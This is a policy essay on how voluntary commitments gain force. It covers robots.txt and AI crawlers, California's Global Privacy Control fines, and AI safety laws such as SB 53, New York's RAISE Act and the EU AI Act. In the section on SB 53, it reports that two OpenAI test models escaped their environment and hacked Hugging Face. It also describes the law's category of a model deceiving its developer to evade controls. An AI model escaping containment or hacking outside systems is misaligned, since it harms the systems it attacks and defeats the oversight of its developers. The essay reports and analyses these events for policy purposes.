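A valid timestamp proves only that a certificate is in the logs, so someone still has to notice a bad one. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not authorized. A company owned by Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates or risk having browsers reject them, two years before it required logging from every authority. After further failures came to light, browser makers decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business in 2017.

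### Archives, newcomers and disguised bots

Publishers that block unknown bots also block some useful ones. More than 340 local news sites in the United States limit the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves copies of web pages, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted in *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. If one of these papers closes, part of its town's public record may disappear. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, wrote in a post quoted by Nieman Lab that limiting the archive "absolutely sucks" but is "also rational", because AI scraping breaks the loose social contract that made such archives possible.

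Blocking does not have to cause this harm, because publishers can easily add an archive or a university researcher to an allowlist. But they often have no commercial reason to do so. Reuters allows bots that offer a "fair value exchange" through licensing, traffic, advertising revenue or a function the site needs, and an archive may offer none of these.

A new search engine has a similar problem, since it can't send visitors to a site until it has crawled enough of the web to attract users. Cloudflare is opening up its verification process, which should help. The company also concedes that its system of trust may not extend beyond those who are in a position to identify themselves, and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

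Gatekeepers may also serve their own interests. Cloudflare profits when publishers worry about bots, and Google's cookie plan might have weakened its advertising rivals while protecting users. But these interests are why gatekeepers act. Reuters, for example, says that the savings from serving fewer bots almost cover its bot-blocking vendor's fees, so it has a reason to keep blocking even if no AI company ever buys a license. It is more useful to ask who can restrain a gatekeeper. Site owners can override Cloudflare's settings or move to a competitor, and the CMA supervised Google's plan for more than three years. A crawler operator that thinks Cloudflare has misjudged it has less leverage.

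Disguised bots are the most serious difficulty. INMA, an association of news publishers, reports in *News companies are doubling down to fight against AI Web scrapers* that blocking AI companies has led to third-party scrapers that supply those companies with articles and advertise that they can get past paywalls.

Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. replies that the aim is friction. Her company's approach delays most scrapers by two seconds, and those that route their requests through home internet connections have to pay for the connections. In the model, this lowers T. It should stop a scraper that needs millions of low-value pages more often than one that wants a particular news story, which may be worth far more than the connections cost.

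Partial enforcement can increase the competitive pressure on honest companies. A company that names its crawler and accepts being refused access goes without articles that a rival can buy from a scraper. Publishers can reduce that pressure only by catching the scrapers or suing the companies that buy from them.

### Possible gatekeepers for AI safety

A gatekeeper for AI safety would have to control something that frontier labs need, such as computing power, insurance or customers. Companies that control each of these have acted on AI or related risks since 2025, but mostly for reasons other than a lab's safety pledges.

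Cloud companies could refuse computing power to a lab that breaks its safety framework. Microsoft acted against a powerful customer in September 2025, when it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft enforced its terms against mass surveillance, but journalists had to alert it first, and it relied on its own business records rather than the customer's data. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy in this way would not easily notice that a lab had skipped a safety test.

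A cloud provider also might not want to notice that a lab has broken a commitment. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and all three earn money when labs train larger models. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so cutting off a rival lab would look like an attack on a competitor. The largest labs also buy from several suppliers and could move work between them.

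Nvidia has a stronger position because its chips are harder to replace. But it can see little of what buyers do with the chips after delivery, and it has invested in several of the labs that buy from it. The best-known limits on who may have advanced chips are export controls, which governments impose and Nvidia has to follow.

Insurers have a direct reason to care about AI safety, since they pay for accidents. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025 with a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance for companies that pass. This attaches a benefit to a safety check, although it concerns businesses that sell or use agents more than the labs' promises about catastrophic risk. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude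 some AI risks from their policies. An insurer that won't cover a risk at any price gives the company no reason to reduce it. A lab can also operate without insurance unless a law, an investor or a customer requires it.

Large customers are well placed to ask for safeguards that protect themselves. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's software suppliers, complaining that competition had led them to put new features ahead of security. The letter was a request, but a bank of that size can refuse to buy. However, the bank mainly wants to protect its own data and operations, and a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon might still serve it very well.

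Labs can also refuse access to one another. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Anthropic controlled the service, could see who was using it and had a commercial reason to act. All three conditions would rarely hold if a rival broke a safety pledge, because the breach would usually happen on the rival's own computers.

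Governments can set terms as customers without passing a law that applies to every company. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, which the order calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts must include these principles, and a vendor that violates them may have to pay for removing its model. The order concerns political bias, but an agency could similarly write a lab's safety framework into a contract, and the lab could not then change that version without the agency's agreement. A lab that found the terms too expensive could still give up the contract, so the agency's influence would depend on how much the lab needed its business.

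## How web signals gained legal force

A government can also set rules for companies that have never signed a contract with it. California did this with Global Privacy Control, the browser signal modeled on Do Not Track. In November 2026, the state fined three companies more than $5.4 million in total, partly for ignoring such opt-out signals.

### From a right to a fine

Since January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given people the right to tell a business to stop selling their personal information. The act defines a sale as handing over information for money or "other valuable consideration". Websites rarely sell visitors' data for cash, but many let an advertising company's code run on their pages and get better-targeted ads or free analytics in return. The definition is broad enough to cover that exchange.

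Gahnberg points out that the law also put the duty on the owner of the website a person visits. That made the duty easier to enforce, because the owner chooses which companies' code to install on the site, and a regulator can usually find out who the owner is.

Global Privacy Control, which lets users exercise this right through their browser, followed in October 2020. California's regulations already required businesses to accept such browser settings, and in 2021 the attorney general's office named Global Privacy Control as one of them. The office says a business must treat the signal like a click on its "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link.

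In June 2021, investigators began checking whether large retailers kept selling data after receiving the signal, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. They didn't need access to a retailer's servers. An investigator loads a page with the signal off, records what the browser sends to other companies, and repeats the visit with the signal on. If the same advertising companies receive the same identifiers, the site has probably ignored the opt-out. The complaint against Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, alleged that turning on the signal made no difference.

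In August 2022, Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in the first public settlement under the act. The attorney general said that trackers on Sephora's site let other companies see which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins a shopper had put in the cart, and that Sephora had not fixed the problem within the 30 days the law then allowed. The attorney general's office sent notices to other businesses on the same day. Because Sephora settled, no court decided whether its arrangement with those companies was a sale or whether it had to obey the signal.

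### The fines of 2026 and the browser law

The attorney general now shares enforcement with the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy. In November 2026 the agency's cases included four about online tracking:

- FedEx agreed to pay $2.975 million. According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), the company ignored opt-out signals and falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal information.
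- Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, settled for $910,986. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, reports that the agency saw the site's "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker. The joint investigation also produced Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law.
- Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million, test its opt-outs every quarter and publish how many opt-out requests arrive through browser signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).
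- Filson, a clothing retailer, had to pay only $217,987 because it could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine. But it must stop passing Californians' device data to advertising companies until it can certify that it complies with the agency's conditions.

The order against Filson may be a better deterrent than the fine. A company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but while the order lasts, Filson can't earn anything from the conduct that led to it.

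From January 1, 2027, California will also require browser makers to offer an opt-out signal. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566* (2025), the setting must be easy to find, and browser makers are not liable if a website ignores the signal. They do not have to turn the signal on by default, which Microsoft did with Do Not Track in 2012.

Browser makers have started to comply. Edge began rolling out a built-in setting in October (Marteklas, 2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*). Safari's version appeared in a test release in November. Heer (2026, *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*) found that it worked but that users had to turn it on in the "Advanced" tab, away from Apple's other privacy settings. Google will probably show Chrome's setting only where the law requires it (Cubbins, 2026, *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*).

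On December 4, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed regulations that would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to honor a signal before loading tracking technology used to sell or share data. The public can comment until January 20, 2027.

### Do websites comply?

Researchers usually test compliance by reading the short code that a website uses to tell advertising companies whether a visitor has opted out. In the older version, the US Privacy String, the code changes from "1YNN" to "1YYN" when a visitor opts out. If it changes when the browser sends the signal, the site has at least registered the request.

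A 2023 study, using data from the previous August, found that only 12% of 464 sites with this code registered the opt-out. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan, 2023) then tested 25,000 popular sites every month for a year, with the signal off and on. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues) checked 11,708 sites for four kinds of privacy code and counted a site as compliant only if every code it used registered the opt-out. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) has the newest figures, from checks of the old code and its replacement on 7,896 sites.

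| When | Sites counted | Share that registered the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 464 with the old code | 12% |
| November 2022 | 1,408 in Charatan's data that treated visitors as not opted out when the signal was off | 17% |
| November 2023 | 1,592 in Charatan's data, chosen in the same way | 51% |
| December 2023 | 3,226 in the data of Hausladen and colleagues | 44% |
| April 2024 | 3,566 in the data of Hausladen and colleagues | 45% |
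| August 2025 | 1,310 with the old code, in Aziz and Wilson's data | 47% |
| August 2025 | 1,092 with the new code, in Aziz and Wilson's data | 47% |

The studies use different samples and methods, so a difference of a few points between them means little. Overall, though, it is fairly clear that compliance rose sharply from late 2022 and has stayed at around half since late 2023.

These percentages leave out sites that use none of the four codes. Hausladen and colleagues found that only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data used any of them. Some of the others may comply in another way, such as by removing the trackers, which this test can't detect.

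Even if a site changes its code, advertisers may not receive it. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of the advertising companies in their first set of visits never received either code. When they turned on Global Privacy Control, 45.3% of requests to one advertising company, 3Lift, included a code showing the opt-out, compared with only 6.2% of requests to another, Criteo. They also tried opting out in other ways. Depending on the method, 57–64% of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit), but only 5–7% stopped loading them altogether.

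Some of the remaining data transfers may be legal, because a website can still send data to a company that has agreed by contract to use it only on the website's behalf. Those contracts are private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which transfers are legal. The same uncertainty affects an audit by the firm webXray, described in The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). The firm visited more than 7,000 sites with the signal on and reported that Google still tracked visitors in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies were necessary for operations.

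California law does not prohibit cookies, so a cookie alone doesn't prove a sale. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that WebXray also has an interest in finding violations, since it markets its tool to people bringing privacy lawsuits. But according to the audit, Meta's code never checked for the signal, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

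Since January 2026, websites have also had to tell visitors that they honored the signal. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many sites do this so confusingly that he wonders whether it is deliberate. A notice's placement also seems to affect whether visitors understand it. In Charatan's experiment with a fake furniture shop, some versions of the site displayed a notice that the signal was being ignored. When the notice was in the middle of the page, 38% of participants understood that the shop sold their data, compared with 17.6% when it was in the footer.

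### How much did enforcement change?

The number of sites in Charatan's sample that honored the signal rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, but by only 99 more over the next ten months. So whatever caused most of the increase happened around the start of 2023.

The effect of fines is hard to isolate because several things changed at about that time. The Sephora settlement was a few months old. On January 1, an amended version of the privacy act took effect, and companies lost the guaranteed chance to fix a violation before the attorney general could penalize them. The amended act also rewarded compliance by letting sites that honored the signal omit the opt-out link. The number of sites that honored the signal and had no such link rose from 23 to 197, which accounts for more than a third of the increase.

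A few software companies may also have caused much of the change. Many websites use an outside vendor to manage their privacy settings. Aziz and Wilson found the vendor OneTrust on 17.8% of the sites they could load, so an update by OneTrust could change the behavior of hundreds of sites whose owners had never considered the Sephora case.

Charatan saw no jump in July 2023, when enforcement of the amended act was due to begin. But a court had just delayed enforcement of the new regulations until March 29, 2024, although the state could still enforce the act itself and its older regulations. Hausladen and colleagues measured compliance before and after March 29 and found 43% in February and 45% in April. The increase was small, but the April measurement came only a few weeks after the deadline.

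The fines don't explain the whole rise from 12%. The law as a whole clearly mattered, since fewer than ten websites had adopted Global Privacy Control in February 2021, and Do Not Track made little progress without a law. The effect of individual penalties is much harder to see, and the fines of November 2026 came after all of these measurements.

The chance of a fine also remains low. In Aziz and Wilson's sample, 700 sites with the older code failed to register the opt-out. Some of them may not have broken the law, but at four cases a month, CalPrivacy would need more than 14 years to handle them all.

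### What American courts have made of robots.txt

California's privacy act requires businesses to honor Global Privacy Control, but no American statute requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, so site owners have to rely on older areas of law.

Contract law may give robots.txt legal force. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that the file can be an offer of access on certain terms, which a company accepts by sending its crawler. They rely on *Register.com v. Verio*, a 2004 case in which a federal appeals court held that a company can accept terms by knowingly taking a benefit offered on those terms, even if it never clicks "I agree". They concede that only litigation can settle whether that reasoning applies to robots.txt.

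There are good reasons to doubt that robots.txt can form a contract. The official standard describes its rules as requests, which weakens the argument that they are binding. Verio also knew Register.com's terms because it saw them repeatedly. The operator of a crawler that never opens robots.txt can more plausibly argue that it did not know the terms, so this theory could favor companies that don't check the file over those that do.

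Websites have had more success with their ordinary terms of service. When LinkedIn tried to stop the company hiQ from scraping its public profiles, an appeals court found that the federal computer hacking law probably did not cover scraping public pages, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Contract claims can also fail. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed X's claims against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because X was trying to use a contract to control material that copyright law let others copy.

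Under copyright law, robots.txt mainly affects whether a crawler had permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court found that an author had implicitly licensed Google to store copies of his pages because he knew how to prevent it and chose not to. Chang and He infer that an owner who wants to deny such a license should say so in robots.txt. But in a 2013 case between the Associated Press and the news-monitoring service Meltwater, another court refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt ban as permission.

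American copyright law allows fair use without a license, so an AI company may not need permission for its copying. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted that defense for training on books, though one excluded pirated copies kept in a permanent library and the other stressed that the plaintiffs had presented weak evidence of harm. If training on a web page is fair use, the owner can't make it infringement by adding a line to robots.txt.

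The last possible legal basis for enforcing robots.txt is the ban on circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI violated this ban by ignoring its robots.txt files, but a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't stop anyone from walking on the lawn.

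A 2007 Pennsylvania case came out slightly differently. The court accepted that a robots.txt file could count as an access control when the Internet Archive was using such files to decide which of its stored pages to show the public. The difference was that the archive's own servers were refusing requests. By the same reasoning, a site that blocks a crawler should have a stronger claim than one that only posts a request not to crawl.

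### Europe's opt-out

European copyright law gives a machine-readable refusal more force. A copyright exception in a 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which the EU's AI Act treats as including AI training. The exception does not apply once the owner has validly reserved the right to make such copies. For material online, the owner should make this reservation in a machine-readable way.

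Courts are still working out what counts as a valid reservation. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court let a news-monitoring company rely on the exception because the publishers' robots.txt files excluded only certain AI crawlers by name. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court held that a plain-language ban in a picture agency's terms was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021. A site owner can therefore object in words any person would understand and still fail to reserve the right.

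The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and following these reservations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as the 2022 standard defines it, and to honor other suitable machine-readable signals. They also commit not to bypass paywalls and other effective technical barriers.

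The commitment covers crawlers that other companies run on a signatory's behalf, so a signatory cannot avoid it by outsourcing the crawling. But it concerns crawling for training data, so it does not settle what a company should do when a user asks a chatbot to open a page. It also may not cover buying an existing collection of text, since that is different from hiring someone to crawl.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for violations since August 2026.

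### When a courtesy becomes a law

Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, thinks giving robots.txt legal force would be a serious mistake. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (Kahle, 2025), he urged the engineers working on AI preferences to leave AI out of the standard, because he thought adding it would invite legislators to make the file legally binding.

His practical objection is that the file often doesn't reflect what the owner wants. A technician may block crawlers to solve a temporary problem, and then nobody removes the rule. Kahle recalls a deputy librarian of Congress who could not get such a rule lifted for a section of the library's own website, even though the material was in the public domain. On a large platform, the file reflects what the platform's operator wants, which may not be what the people who wrote the pages want.

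A voluntary standard lets crawler operators use judgment about such mistakes. An archive can decide that a forgotten rule shouldn't erase part of the public record, and the Internet Archive has ignored robots.txt on some sites for years. If every line were legally binding, a cautious operator would have to obey the mistakes too. Companies might also start asking which lines their lawyers say they must follow instead of what a site owner would reasonably want.

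The history of Global Privacy Control provides some evidence for this worry. The amended California act raised one of its size thresholds from 50,000 consumers to 100,000, and about 24% of the sites in Charatan's study that had offered an opt-out link then stopped offering any opt-out. Charatan thinks these were mostly businesses that the law no longer covered. Apparently, they had offered opt-outs because the law required it, not on principle. Google also apparently plans to show Chrome's setting only where the law requires it.

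But Hausladen and colleagues cite research showing that California's opt-out rules also spread to states with weaker privacy laws or none. And Global Privacy Control had hardly any voluntary compliance to lose.

robots.txt is different because many crawlers already follow it voluntarily, so Kahle has a strong case against making every line enforceable. His argument is weaker against a law limited to one clearly stated purpose, such as a refusal of AI training, which a technician is unlikely to write by accident. The training opt-out that four AI companies backed in October 2026 would make that easier. The voluntary system was also weakening before any such law applied to it.

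### When breaking a promise is deception

A voluntary promise can also become enforceable without a law on its subject. The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. According to Gahnberg, supporters of Do Not Track originally counted on this power. Companies would promise to follow a code of conduct, and the FTC would pursue those that broke it.

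The FTC's case against Google over Apple's Safari browser shows how this can work. Safari blocked most third-party cookies by default, and Google told Safari users that leaving this setting alone had the same effect as opting out of its targeted ads. But Safari would accept a company's cookies if the user submitted a form to that company. Google's advertising code submitted an invisible form without the user doing anything, and Safari then accepted its cookies. Jonathan Mayer, who later resigned from the Do Not Track group, published the discovery in February 2012.

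That August, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. Google took in about that much revenue every four hours that year. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group. A company that publicly claims to follow a voluntary code can therefore face a government penalty for breaking it.

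The case established less than the size of the penalty suggests. Google denied the allegations and settled, so no court ruled on whether it had deceived anyone. The FTC alleged that Google had misled users about getting around a browser's privacy setting, not that getting around the setting was illegal in itself.

The FTC could demand a fine only because Google was already under a 2011 order, which settled a privacy complaint about its social network Buzz and prohibited Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It can obtain an order, which usually lasts 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. In the model, f may be close to zero for the first broken promise and large for later ones.

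Deception law also does little to stop a company from withdrawing a promise. If OpenAI ignored robots.txt with ChatGPT-User while still promising to obey it, someone could argue that it misled site owners, although the FTC would have to show that site owners counted as consumers. Once OpenAI had changed its documentation, the old promise could no longer mislead anyone about what the crawler would do next.

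As with Do Not Track, a company can avoid the risk by promising nothing or by making a promise too vague to be false. California passed a law, effective in 2014, to stop websites from staying silent about the header. As Hausladen and colleagues explain, the law required websites to say whether they honored Do Not Track, but not to honor it. A website could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal.

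## How AI safety pledges are becoming law

California has gone further with AI companies than it did with Do Not Track. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they write the framework themselves.

Lawmakers took this design from the companies. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026). AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. So the state lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies report.

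### Who has to do what under SB 53

A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Only large frontier developers need a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or the required strength of the safeguards. A company could probably meet the outside assessment requirement by writing that it hires testers when it thinks they would be useful.

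A large developer also has to

- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
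- publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification.

It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Legislature's analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

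In the model, a penalty deters only breaches worth less than the penalty, even if every breach is penalized. A company whose new AI model earns $10 million a day would earn back a $1 million fine in under two and a half hours. The attorney general might count several violations in one release, and bad publicity would also hurt the company, so the real deterrent is larger than $1 million. But the fine alone will not determine whether a frontier lab delays a major product.

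The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A new lab with billions in investment but little revenue could train a very capable model. It would still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the clause provides no fine for failing to do so.

### The first alleged breach and the hack the law missed

The first public allegation of a violation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that criticized the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, argued that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards were required only if the model could work alone for long periods, and its tests had not shown that ability. OpenAI admitted, however,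 that it had no definitive way to measure it.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the case reached court, a judge would decide what OpenAI's framework meant. Before 2026, nobody outside the company had the power to do that. The ambiguity could still help OpenAI, since the company wrote the text and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

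Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He says the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes it.

A more serious event in July 2026 did not trigger the law at all. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this itself. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why it did not have to. The definition covers four kinds of event:

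1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

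A hack that injures nobody does not fit the first three categories, and OpenAI could dispute whether it meets several conditions of the fourth. Even a theft of model weights, which companies promised in 2023 to prevent, would not count under the first category unless somebody got hurt. According to the legislature's analysis, a late amendment limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Without that amendment, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape.

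Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards the outcome as a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defines such an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face case but might not cover the next incident.

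The state can still investigate under other laws. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced that it had ordered OpenAI to hand over information about the incidents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers. Neither the Codex complaint nor the hack seems to have led to a fine under SB 53.

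### When a company weakens its framework

Under SB 53, a company that finds its framework too strict can change it without anyone's approval, and its justification for the change doesn't have to meet any standard. The law raises the cost of breaking a promise but adds very little to e, the cost of leaving or rewriting it. In the model, a company that can rewrite its promise for free will ignore a fine of any size.

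The 30-day period is a further weakness because it apparently lets a company relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later. The company would, however, risk a claim that the old text had misled people in the meantime. Anthropic's own rule is stricter than the law, requiring a new version to be public by the day it takes effect.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally required document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its general duty to pause from the voluntary policy, so the framework provisions of SB 53 may not have applied to the change.

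SB 53 does prohibit a large developer from breaking its framework first and changing it afterwards. In 2024, Anthropic missed some of its own testing requirements and then relaxed them. A large developer that did this with its official framework under SB 53 would have broken the law as soon as it missed the requirements. It has to change the framework before it acts. Employees, journalists and legislators can then see the change and the company's justification, which is useful if one of them can do something about it.

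### New York, and attempts to override the states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

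The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. Large developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The $500 million revenue threshold replaced one based on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

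New York kept some provisions that are tougher than California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of 15 days. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists additions on ownership disclosures and regulatory oversight. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. If those rules specify what a framework must contain, a company will find it harder to satisfy the act with a weak one. Illinois has enacted a third law of this type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

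Congress could override all three, and SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law that preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges.

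A more serious attempt came in June 2026 from two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But in return for preemption, the draft would have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Congress has not passed it.

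### The European route

The EU imposed legal duties first and then asked companies to help work out the details. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, secure it, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

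The European Commission's code of practice has a chapter on safety and security that describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it commit to

- write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept and how they will decide;
- go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable;
- have independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions;
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it;
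- report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the act.

Under EU rules, a signatory can rewrite its framework, but it has to show the AI Office the new version, and a weaker framework doesn't change its duty to reduce systemic risks. The Commission can decide that a company followed its framework perfectly and still did too little, a power that California's attorney general doesn't have under SB 53.

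Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which would matter even to a frontier lab.

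The Commission has not yet publicly used these powers against one. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's hacks, including whether their models had attacked any organizations in the EU. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

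The AI Act exempts research, and the models broke out during testing, so the legal difficulty is similar to California's. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the act's reach when the inquiry became public. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, two of the strictest AI laws in force will not have covered these events, because lawmakers worried mainly about released models or very large harms.

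### What binds American companies at the federal level

The federal government has no general AI safety statute. It has relied on invitations, promises and an older power over exports.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the resulting system works like licensing.

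Export controls are binding law, and a company that ignores them can face heavy fines and criminal charges. Once the government has used them to take a leading lab's products off the market, other labs have a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" request. A lab can read SB 53 to find out exactly what it must publish, but it has much less information about the administration's framework. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Outsiders can't tell whether the government holds back models because they are dangerous or for some other reason.

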